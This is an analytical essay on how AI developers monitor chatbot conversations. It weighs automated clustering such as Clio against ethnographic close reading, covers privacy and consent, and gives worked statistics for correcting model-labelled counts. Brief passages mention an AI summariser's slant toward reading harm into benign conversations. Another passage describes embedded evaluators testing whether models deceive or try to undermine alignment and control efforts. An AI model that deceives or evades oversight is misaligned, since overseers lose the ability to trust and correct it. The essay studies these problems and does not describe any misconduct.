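This is a good answer to the claim that a large system has to standardise descriptions before it can process them, but it doesn't refute the claim that comparison needs standard categories. If one conversation scores 2 for confusion about idioms under one codebook, and another scores 2 for ritual insults under a different codebook, the two scores can't be compared. To report how many conversations involved manipulation this month, the team would have to decide which labels from which codebooks count as manipulation, which would create a standard category.

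The proposal would still have two benefits. Because the team would keep the local labels and standardise later, it could count again under a different rule. Some uses also need no comparison. For example, replying to the cousins only requires a chatbot to understand them.

The labour would also return, because people would still have to check the coding. Sharma and colleagues had a person check 50 conversations to validate their disempowerment ratings, which was too few for rare harms. If a model wrote 1,000 codebooks and people checked each one on 50 conversations, at half an hour per conversation, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. A team could check only some codebooks, but showing that the one for the cousins' insults worked would be little evidence that the one for idioms did.

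Of the several objections Kommers and colleagues raise to their own proposal, the most relevant is that a system might claim to have escaped standardisation when it has only made it harder to see. One model would write all the codebooks, so its tendencies could appear in all of them. They connect this to Donna Haraway's argument that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that scientists who think they are neutral impose their own. They also cite Karen Barad's argument that making something legible changes it. For example, a music service that sorts listeners by taste helps create the tastes it measures.

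Clio's cluster descriptions provide evidence of hidden standardisation. They are verbal and look specific to each cluster, but Anthropic warns in its appendix that they sometimes "assume the worst". The prompt instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude already tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms. Ordinary guidance on a legal question can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging can become "overconfidence". Because the wording differs between clusters, a reader might not notice that the descriptions share the same slant.

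Similar problems arise when Claude has to give an answer for every user. Anthropic imagines a study that asks about every user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable". It also advises against citing Clio's published accuracy figures to support clusters about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, because the tests covered only topics. In the pilot, Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions after concluding that the wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

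The remaining objections that Kommers and colleagues consider are about power. Even if models could represent meaning well, governments and companies might not use the result to help anyone. They reply that good political solutions will need the technology to exist first. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect helpful uses to come before harmful ones.

### Consent and the loss of detail

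An ethnographer normally asks people before studying them, and they can refuse, ask the researcher to leave something out, or correct a misunderstanding on the next visit. These options don't always protect them. Nancy Scheper-Hughes gave the Irish village in her *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics* (1979) a false name, but people there recognised themselves and resented what she had written. When she went back in 1999, they made her leave. Still, they knew who had studied them and could tell her what they thought of the book.

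Most chatbot users have agreed to a company's terms and will never learn that a study included their conversation. Anthropic's interviews come closer to fieldwork. According to their privacy notice, participants make choices during the session about how Anthropic uses their answers, and Anthropic may email them the findings. It may also combine their answers with aggregate summaries of their Claude use. Emailing published findings falls short of member checking, though, because the findings are already fixed when participants read them.

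Privacy protection also conflicts with thick description. A woman might talk to a chatbot at two in the morning because her husband has dementia and wakes then, when her friends are asleep. These details explain what she is doing, but together they might identify her to a neighbour. A cluster description such as "users seek support with caring for relatives" would protect her but lose the explanation. Ethnographers can sometimes ask permission to keep a detail, or change one that doesn't matter. Automatic removal, as in Clio's privacy layers, gives her no chance to say which details matter.

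Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy limits how much detail they can extract. In the audit of the 2026 pilot, researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the cluster descriptions and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to restrict detail further by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a cluster and making descriptions less likely to repeat users' distinctive phrasing. These precautions are sensible, but readers also rely on distinctive phrasing to tell that someone was joking. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can still leak personal details, and they dispute that the audit rules this out.

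Anonymity also protects individuals better than groups. Anthropic's privacy rules for such studies count a finding about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, as a possible harm. They exclude findings about very large groups, since nobody could show that a particular person belonged to one. That is a reasonable way to define privacy, but people can also object to an account of their community that names nobody, as the Balinese students did to Geertz's, if they recognise that it is about them.

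Clio's research runs give up detail to protect privacy, and its safety runs do the opposite. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that in research runs, employees can't see raw conversations and never analyse a particular person. In safety runs, authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't take automated action based only on clusters. The detail that thick description needs is therefore available mainly for people under suspicion, who have most reason to be guarded. The carer appears in a research run as part of a total. If a safety run flagged her, staff could read everything she had written, but they would be looking for a violation.

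Some users are also easier to study than others. The pilot drew only on individual plans, leaving out business customers and developers who build on Claude. Tamkin and colleagues exclude some trusted organisations from safety analysis because of agreements not to retain their data. Unlike organisations, individuals mostly can't negotiate such terms and have to accept the standard ones or go elsewhere.

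### When people know that something is interpreting them

A thin record can do harm when someone powerful treats it as complete. *Scale and the Gaze of a Machine* (Beckwith and Sherry, 2020) describes a factory camera system that had learned to recognise the steps of technicians' procedures. Beckwith and Sherry saw an experienced technician stop to help a colleague, as his job required, and then return to his task. The system could register only that a step had taken too long. Some managers wanted to know every time it detected something unexpected. Beckwith and Sherry, who work at Intel, had to explain why managers shouldn't always have that information.

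They call this a "failure of description". A thicker description would clear the helpful technician, but a system that could interpret the whole scene could also show managers which colleague keeps needing help, and perhaps what the two of them said about the managers. Kommers and colleagues have the same worry at the scale of a country. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the state needs spies and informants to find out what people think. A state that could run automated interpretation over everyone's messages would need far fewer. Limits on who may use monitoring become more important as the descriptions get thicker, because users can learn more from them.

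People also change what they write when they think someone is watching. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013, even though the articles were legal to read. This is only indirect evidence, because reading an encyclopaedia is different from confiding in a chatbot, but personal conversations seem at least as likely to be affected.

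Tamkin and colleagues list the risk that some users will see Clio as invasive and lose trust. That would hurt monitoring as well as reputation, because users might change what they write. Someone who fears that a partner, an employer or the authorities might see the conversation would probably be among the first to leave things out. A manipulator might keep using the system but write a more convincing cover story. The logs would then be less informative about the people a safety team most wants to understand, and a drop in reports of distress might only mean that people had stopped mentioning it.

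Ethnographers also have this problem, but they can sometimes overcome it. When Geertz and his wife arrived in their Balinese village, people ignored them. Then the police raided a cockfight, and the Geertzes ran away with everyone else instead of showing their papers. The next day the villagers teased them about it and began to talk to them. An automated reader has no comparable way to earn trust, because users don't meet it. A company can explain what its tools do and who sees the results, but users have to trust that the explanation is true.

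### Letting outsiders in

One way to check that word is to let outsiders watch how a company works. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu proposed "ethnographic audit trails" for this purpose. Programmers already use software that logs every change to their code. An ethnographer in the lab would keep a parallel log of why people made the changes, which alternatives they considered and who influenced the decision.

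Wu based the idea on fieldwork from October to December 2023 in the AI lab of a foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. The lab was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. He joined meetings online, made two trips to the lab in Belgrade, and asked developers to explain what he had seen. He concluded that every design decision about a model is both technical and ethical, and that audits of finished models miss how developers made those decisions.

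Wu was a paid intern at the foundation, and he thinks he got in partly because he could code a little. He noticed a "skill-to-access" ratio, in which people who could help with harder tasks earned more trust and saw more of the system. This could make it hard for the people best trained in interpretation to reach the places where interpretation matters most. He also concedes that his method takes more labour and scales less well than benchmarks, and that nobody has yet tested it as an audit.

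Ethnography's poor scalability matters less if the ethnographer studies the monitoring team. A developer may have millions of users, but only a few people write the schemas used by its models to assess them. One ethnographer could record why those people chose a minimum cluster size, or why they treated accepting a chatbot's draft unchanged as a warning sign. The staff could also give or refuse consent individually, which users can't do in practice. The record would contain little about what users meant, but it could show how the company came to interpret them as it did.

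In October and November 2026, two developers began admitting outside evaluators on terms that somewhat resemble Wu's. The evaluators are AI specialists rather than ethnographers, but part of the case for admitting them is ethnographic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company runs and supervises a model can matter as much for safety as what the model is like. Apollo, which was hoping to do this work itself, gives the example of how a company responds to concerning behaviour, which nobody can find out by testing the finished model.

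Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the evaluators publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

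In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

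Anthropic made no redactions to an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms let it veto the whole review. The reviewers had based their work on a single internal report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access seem to learn more that they can't share.

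Redaction is a particular problem for interpretive work. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Readers of METR's assessment can't see this evidence and suggest a different interpretation, so they must rely on METR's judgement. With a list of the missing evidence, they can at least see where they are relying on it.

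OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported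 that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Six weeks is short for ethnography, but long enough to notice which test results people in an office argue about and which they ignore. None of these arrangements is designed to bring evaluators closer to users. In Anthropic's spring pilot, METR studied coding sessions only through aggregate results, and Anthropic's own employees can't read raw conversations in research runs either. An evaluator with an employee's access might learn why the monitoring team interprets a cluster as manipulation, but still couldn't question the person who sent the six o'clock messages.

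## How can close reading be combined with large-scale classification?

A monitoring team that can't read every conversation has to decide which ones people will read and how their reading should inform the large-scale classification. Researchers have tried at least four ways to combine the two, which differ in what passes between the close reading and the classification.

| Design | What passes between reading and counting |
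|---|---|
| Fieldwork before counting | A definition of what to count |
| Patterns for people to read | A pattern goes to the readers, and a sharper claim comes back for testing |
| Machine failure as a guide | A list of puzzling cases |
| A random sample read closely | Readers' labels, which correct the model's total |

### Fieldwork before counting

In *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, Reva Schwartz objects to fixing evaluation criteria before observing any users. For example, a developer could quickly count how many people rely too much on its chatbot by writing a definition first and having a model apply it to a million conversations. Schwartz calls this approach prescriptive and thinks most AI evaluation works this way. She takes the term from linguistics, where prescriptive accounts lay down how people ought to speak and descriptive accounts record how they do speak. She counts Clio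 as descriptive, but thinks thick description can go further, especially if evaluators also record what users did with the answers they got.

Schwartz would begin with field tests in which evaluators give people realistic scenarios and watch how they come to rely on the system, repeating this over several rounds. The evaluators would settle on a definition of over-reliance only after these rounds, then validate the definition and apply it at scale.

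Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, turn this into a procedure. A team talks to the people who choose, use, oversee or are subject to an AI system, and records their worries in their own words. The team then names a construct for each worry and lists what someone could observe to measure it. The resulting document, called a Context Brief, also records what nobody knows yet and whether finding out would take a test on a computer or observation in the workplace.

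Their example is an invented rail company that hires controllers in 20 regions. It wants to use a tool that ranks applicants, with a chatbot that staff can ask about them. One worry is that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills. The procedure turns this worry into the construct "over-reliance". The brief then describes how this might happen. Staff have many applications and little time, and they are getting used to trusting whoever the tool ranks first. Evaluators would therefore want to know how often staff overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. Before counting anything, they would also want to check that the system records overrulings, since otherwise the log would show none even if staff often overruled the ranking.

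Holmes and colleagues concede that a hypothetical case can't stand in for a real one, that the procedure depends on documents that are often incomplete or out of date, and that many organisations lack the skills for it. They would let language models summarise policies and logs, but think direct contact with staff is usually the only way to discover informal workarounds and time pressure. Much of the contact they describe is interviews, workshops and mock-ups, which fall well short of ethnography. People can misjudge their own work, as METR's software developers did. Turning a worry into a construct can also lose detail. The worry about the ranking tool was partly about lost skills, which a count of accepted rankings would not measure.

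Fieldwork can suggest things to count that analysts would not have thought of. *Contextual Analytics* (2018), by the consulting firms ReD Associates and Cognizant, describes a project on credit card fraud. A large American bank had been searching its data for unusual spending, with poor results. The consultants spent time with fraudsters in New York and Boston and learned that they have goods delivered to vacant houses. A bank could therefore compare card transactions with listings of houses for sale. The firms were selling this service, so their claims for it call for some caution, but the clue is a good one. A safety team that talked to people who had left controlling partners might find similar clues, such as users asking for messages timed to arrive while their partner is out with friends.

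### Patterns for people to read

Fieldworkers can learn only about the people they meet, but a computer can first look for patterns across a whole collection of material, and people can then interpret those patterns. The sociologist Laura Nelson's *Computational Grounded Theory* (2020) presents a three-step method for doing this. It extends grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand.

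Nelson's example concerns two waves of the American women's movement, one ending in 1920 and the other beginning in 1964. Similar arguments had divided both. She had about a million words from four organisations, one in Chicago and one in New York for each wave.

Nelson first used a computer to detect patterns. She compared how often each organisation used each word, since words much more common in one organisation's texts are a clue to what sets that organisation apart. She also ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The researcher has to choose the number of groups. With 20, the model put car maintenance and gonorrhoea into one topic, and with 50, it split the classes at Hull House, the earlier Chicago organisation, into three. She settled on 40. Looking at the resulting lists, she noticed that the New York words tended to be abstract, such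 as "history" and "oppression", while the Chicago words were concrete, such as "hospital" and "Nixon". She had missed this when reading the texts sentence by sentence.

Nelson then went back to reading, starting with the ten documents that scored highest on each of the 12 main topics. She found that the Chicago groups met particular needs and then tried to hand the work over to the city. Hull House had kept three shower baths in its basement, which helped make the case for Chicago's first public bath house. Some sixty years later, the Chicago Women's Liberation Union was offering pregnancy tests on Saturdays. The New York groups reasoned from the experiences of individual women to claims about society. While reading, Nelson also came to suspect that New York writers more often named individuals and Chicago writers more often named organisations, an idea she had not got from the word lists.

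In the last step, she tested both patterns by computer on all the texts. The New York texts were 6% more abstract than the Chicago texts on a scale built from people's ratings of how concrete words are. For comparison, a work by Kant and Wikipedia's page on Germany differed by 16%. The New York texts named 2,775 individuals and 1,799 organisations, and the Chicago texts named 3,421 individuals and 5,567 organisations.

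Nelson used a computer to test her interpretation, which could have failed the test. But she tested it on the same texts that had suggested it. The results show that the pattern extends beyond the passages she read closely, but not that other organisations in the two cities would fit it. A monitoring team could do better with little extra work by looking for patterns in half of a month's conversations and testing them on the other half.

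*Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) objects that this method lets the computer lead the analysis, and proposes that it assist the researcher instead. The paper disputes the assumptions that clusters are natural groupings of meaning, that a researcher can understand the texts with limited immersion, and that indirect checks are enough to validate a measurement. The topic that combined cars with gonorrhoea supports the objection about clusters, and Nelson acknowledges that researchers should choose the number of topics by how useful the output is. *A novel, human-in-the-loop computational grounded theory framework for big social data* (Alqazlan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a version that gives people a larger role.

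Clio automates the detection step. Anyone who looked at the flagged conversations and recognised Dungeons & Dragons was doing the second step, and could have tested whether the game explained the classifier's false alarms by counting how many of them mentioned it. But in Clio's research runs, analysts can't open the conversations behind a cluster. Even when they can, reading the documents that score highest on a topic favours typical cases. In a cluster of people asking for help with messages to a partner, the novelist would probably be near the edge, so readers should also sample conversations from there.

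### Learning from a machine's mistakes

In *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) found a use for a classifier's errors. They started from Ryle's example of a wink, which looks the same as an involuntary twitch. Similarly, someone who reacts to a Facebook post with a laughing face may be amused, sarcastic or desperate, and the face looks the same each time.

They had a large collection of posts and comments from public Danish Facebook pages. They selected comments whose writers had also left one of five emoji reactions on the same post: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". "Love" was by far the most common, so they deleted comments at random until each reaction had 35,000, or 175,000 in all. They trained a small neural network on 80% of these to predict the reaction from the words of the comment, ignoring their order. It was right for 51% of the remaining comments, compared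 with 20% for random guessing.

Researchers in their lab, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, then played against the network on a home-made arcade machine over five days. The machine showed plain text without the names, profile pictures and threads that people normally rely on. The researchers got 52% of their 188 guesses right.

The ethnographers and the network also made some of the same mistakes. Both guessed "angry" for 22% of the "sad" reactions, and neither often confused "angry" with "love". But the network mistook 16% of the "wow" reactions for "haha", while the ethnographers mistook only 3%. The ethnographers guessed "love" too often, probably because they were used to seeing it often on Facebook and the researchers had evened out the number of each reaction. The ethnographers' percentages are rough because they made 188 guesses, an average of fewer than 40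 per reaction.

Neither the network nor the ethnographers were good at imitating a Facebook user, but the network was fairly good at imitating an ethnographer's guesses. Munk and colleagues were more interested in using the network's failures to find comments worth interpreting. When the network was right, there was often little to interpret. For example, when a charity asked people to donate a chicken to a poor family, one commenter asked how many of the "chickens" would end up as fat salaries for managers. The network correctly predicted the "angry" reaction.

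The comments that the network misclassified were stranger. When a page reported that a driver had died after a crash, someone remarked to a friend that it had been pretty bad after all and chose the "haha" reaction, where the network had predicted "sad". Another commenter said they would definitely run through a pile of autumn leaves, not around it, and also chose "haha", where the network had predicted "love". Munk and colleagues suggest that the first reaction might be morbid humour, and that the second person might have felt silly about admitting to a childish pleasure. The network's only contribution to these interpretations was to pick out the comments.

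The idea is better than the evidence for it. Munk and colleagues present five successes and five failures, which is too few to show that failures are usually more ambiguous. They describe the examples as randomly selected, but all five failures have a "haha" reaction, which would be very unlikely if they were drawn at random from all the network's mistakes. Some failures must also be due to the network's limits, since it ignores word order and will fail on sentences that any Dane could understand. A network that is wrong half the time also picks out half the material for close reading, which is little help to someone with a million conversations.

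In 2022 the researchers assumed that no computer could write a thick description. Language models now produce something that at least looks like one, so the Thick Machine's technology is mainly of historical interest. The researchers knew where the network had failed because each commenter had left an emoji reaction. Chatbot users rarely label what they meant, so applying the idea today would require a substitute for the emoji.

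A team might instead use disagreement among current models to choose conversations for close reading. It could ask several models what the user with the six o'clock messages is doing, and give readers the conversations on which the models disagree. This should turn up cases where the log supports more than one interpretation, but it would also turn up cases where the models only apply a badly worded label differently. It would miss any case that all the models get wrong in the same way, as they might with the Roblox player's mocking "skill improvement".

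One result suggests caution about using disagreement between models to find ambiguous conversations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found no significant correlation between how well people agreed on a labelling task and how often models' labels for it led to wrong conclusions. Models apparently don't go wrong more often on tasks that people find hard. But the study compared whole tasks, not single passages, and the researchers had removed items on which annotators disagreed, so it doesn't settle whether models disagree more on ambiguous passages. A team could test this on its own data by mixing 100 conversations on which the models disagree with 100 on which they agree. Readers who don't know which are which would then judge whether each conversation has more than one plausible interpretation. If they find as much ambiguity in both groups, the models'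 disagreement doesn't help identify ambiguous conversations.

Some logs record reactions comparable to an emoji, such as users' ratings and their replies to what the chatbot has written. A model could predict whether a user will accept a draft, and people could then read the conversations where its confident predictions were wrong. For example, a user who rejects an apparently perfect message to their partner may want something they haven't told the chatbot.

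### Correcting the model's count

A team needs a random sample to estimate how common something is, and can't use cases chosen because they are puzzling. Suppose a model flags 20,000 of 1,000,000 conversations as manipulative. Some flags will be false alarms, and the model will have missed some manipulative conversations. If people read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, the team can estimate both kinds of error and correct the count of 20,000.

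Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. It gives every conversation a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (reader's label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person has read the conversation and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the team would select it for reading. If nobody has read it, the second part is zero and the prediction is unchanged. If somebody has read it, the formula multiplies any error in the prediction by 1/π, because the conversation also represents others that nobody read. In the full method, the prediction comes from a second model trained on the readers' labels. The simplest version uses the original flag, so the prediction is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 for an unflagged one.

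Suppose the team reads 1,000 conversations, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Number read | 400 | 600 |
| Manipulation confirmed | 240 (60%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Conversations that each one read represents | 50 | About 1,633 |
| Estimated total | 12,000 | 4,900 |

The readers found 160 false alarms, which represent 8,000 conversations, and three missed cases, which represent 4,900. The corrected total is 20,000 − 8,000 + 4,900, or 16,900.

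The standard error of each group's total is the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share of cases found and *n* is the number read. That gives about 490 for the flagged group and 2,820 for the unflagged group. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2,860. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5,600, so the rough 95% range is 11,300 to 22,500. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where the readers found only three cases.

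This shortcut is unreliable for so few cases, so the team should use an exact interval instead. For three cases in 600, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.45%, or about 1,000 to 14,200 conversations. Adding the 12,000 from the flagged group gives a total of roughly 13,000 to 26,000. The model may therefore have missed almost three times the estimated 4,900 cases.

Reading another 600 flagged conversations would hardly narrow the range, even though those are where the manipulators are. Reading 6,000 unflagged conversations instead of 600 would reduce the margin to about 2,000, but at half an hour each that would take 3,000 hours.

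*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea when readers sample evenly from the whole collection. The method subtracts the model's average error in the sample, called the rectifier, from the model's rate. The paper notes that for a simple average this is the "difference estimator" survey statisticians already knew. An even sample of 1,000 from the same collection would contain about 20 flagged conversations, eight of them false alarms, and about five cases the model had missed. The corrected rate would be 2% − (8 − 5) / 1,000, or 1.7%, which is 17,000 conversations.

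The margin would be about 7,100. If the team had ignored the model and used only the 17 cases in the sample, it would have been about 8,000. The model adds so little because it made 13 errors, almost as many as there were cases. It was more useful for deciding where to read, since reading many more of the flagged conversations cut the margin to 5,600 for the same amount of work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat a model's labels as equal to human ones will plan samples that are too small.

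These methods work even if the model is badly biased, but they have strict sampling requirements. Egami and colleagues require that the team know each conversation's probability of selection and that it never be zero. If staff read only flagged conversations, the other 980,000 have no chance of selection, and no formula can recover what the model missed. Agreements that put some customers' conversations off limits to reviewers have the same effect. A sample from March also can't safely correct April's count if the chatbot or its users have changed.

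The formula assumes that the readers are right. Suppose a second person reads the 400 flagged conversations and confirms only 45%, perhaps because he doesn't count pleading as manipulation. The estimate falls to 9,000 + 4,900, or 13,900. Reading more conversations would not close this gap of 3,000, because it comes from the readers' different judgments. If he also rejected one of the three unflagged cases, the estimate would fall by another 1,600. If both readers' definitions of manipulation are defensible, the team should report both totals.

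The formula also doesn't require close reading. Someone who spends thirty seconds on each conversation with a codebook will produce thin labels, and the correction will give a precise estimate of how often those labels apply. For a thicker description, the team has to give readers enough time and context to work out what the user was doing, and perhaps ask some of the sampled users for an interview. However, those who agreed would not be a random sample, and manipulators would probably be among the first to refuse.

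### False findings from uncorrected labels

Labelling errors can do more damage when a team compares groups, because a model may mislabel what one group says more often than what another says. Ashwin and colleagues found this with interviews of Rohingya refugees.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models redo them, using several prompts for each task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference between two groups in 26% of the tests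 where human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of tests and reversed it in 4%.

Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Egami and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with 90% accurate labels. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 40% of the time.

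A researcher can also try different models and prompts until one gives the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. A developer that wanted to report little harm could keep changing the prompt until it got a low number, and outsiders who saw only the final prompt could not tell. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

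They also tested corrections, including design-based supervised learning. These greatly reduced the number of false differences but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%. Using 1,000 human labels alone lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used the models' labels.

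The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion. More capable models generally did better, so current ones would probably improve on these results, but this would need checking. Error rates were highest for borderline results, approaching 70% in some cases, though a second set of human labels might also have changed some of those conclusions. The study discarded items that people disagreed about and treated the remaining human labels as correct. For a construct such as manipulation, the discarded items could be the ones that most need close reading.

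### Where the combination fails

A report can contain both counts and close reading without either having influenced the other. Often someone finishes the chart and then looks for a vivid case to put beside it. Parts of *Contextual Analytics* come close to recommending this. In a project for a company that was losing skilled employees, data scientists had a list of more than 200 signals that predicted who would leave, but the list meant little to the personnel department. The ethnographers used a framework of employees' values to explain it. The consultants describe the end product of such projects as "numbers made emotional, and stories given statistical weight". But their fieldwork also shaped the predictive model. A team can check whether its close reading was only an illustration by asking whether the count would have changed if the reading had turned out differently.

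Findings can also arrive too late. One of the consultants' clients, a financial company, required drug tests and a four-month application before outsiders could see its data. The ethnographers found that small-business owners with strong ties to their community tended to ignore unsolicited credit offers, and they suggested existing data that could identify such owners. The client replied that turning the findings into variables would take several months. One data analyst had gone along on visits to the businesses, which helped because he understood what the ethnographers meant and could suggest other patterns to look for in the transaction data.

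Delay is worse when studying a chatbot, because the developer may replace the model before the fieldwork ends. Findings about that model's behavior would then be of little use, but findings about why people want help with messages to a partner should last longer. A team could reduce the delay by staying in touch with a small panel of users all year, so that it has someone to ask when a strange cluster appears.

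Random samples often miss rare harms. In the disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues, the most common severe rating applied to about one conversation in 1,300. A random sample of 600 would contain no such conversation about 63% of the time. If the readers found none, the team could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.5%, which allows for up to 5,000 cases in a million conversations.

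The team can improve its chances of finding cases by reading more of the conversations that a model scores as borderline, as long as every other conversation keeps a known chance of selection. But each case found among those other conversations will then greatly increase the estimated total. If readers sample 100 of 900,000 low-scoring conversations and find one case, it adds 9,000 to the estimate.

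If a harm occurs only a few times a year, a sample small enough to read closely is unlikely to contain a case. The team has to rely on classifiers set to accept many false positives, and on reports from users, their families or the police. Once it has a case, the team can read it closely for early signs that the classifiers missed, then search the remaining logs for those signs.
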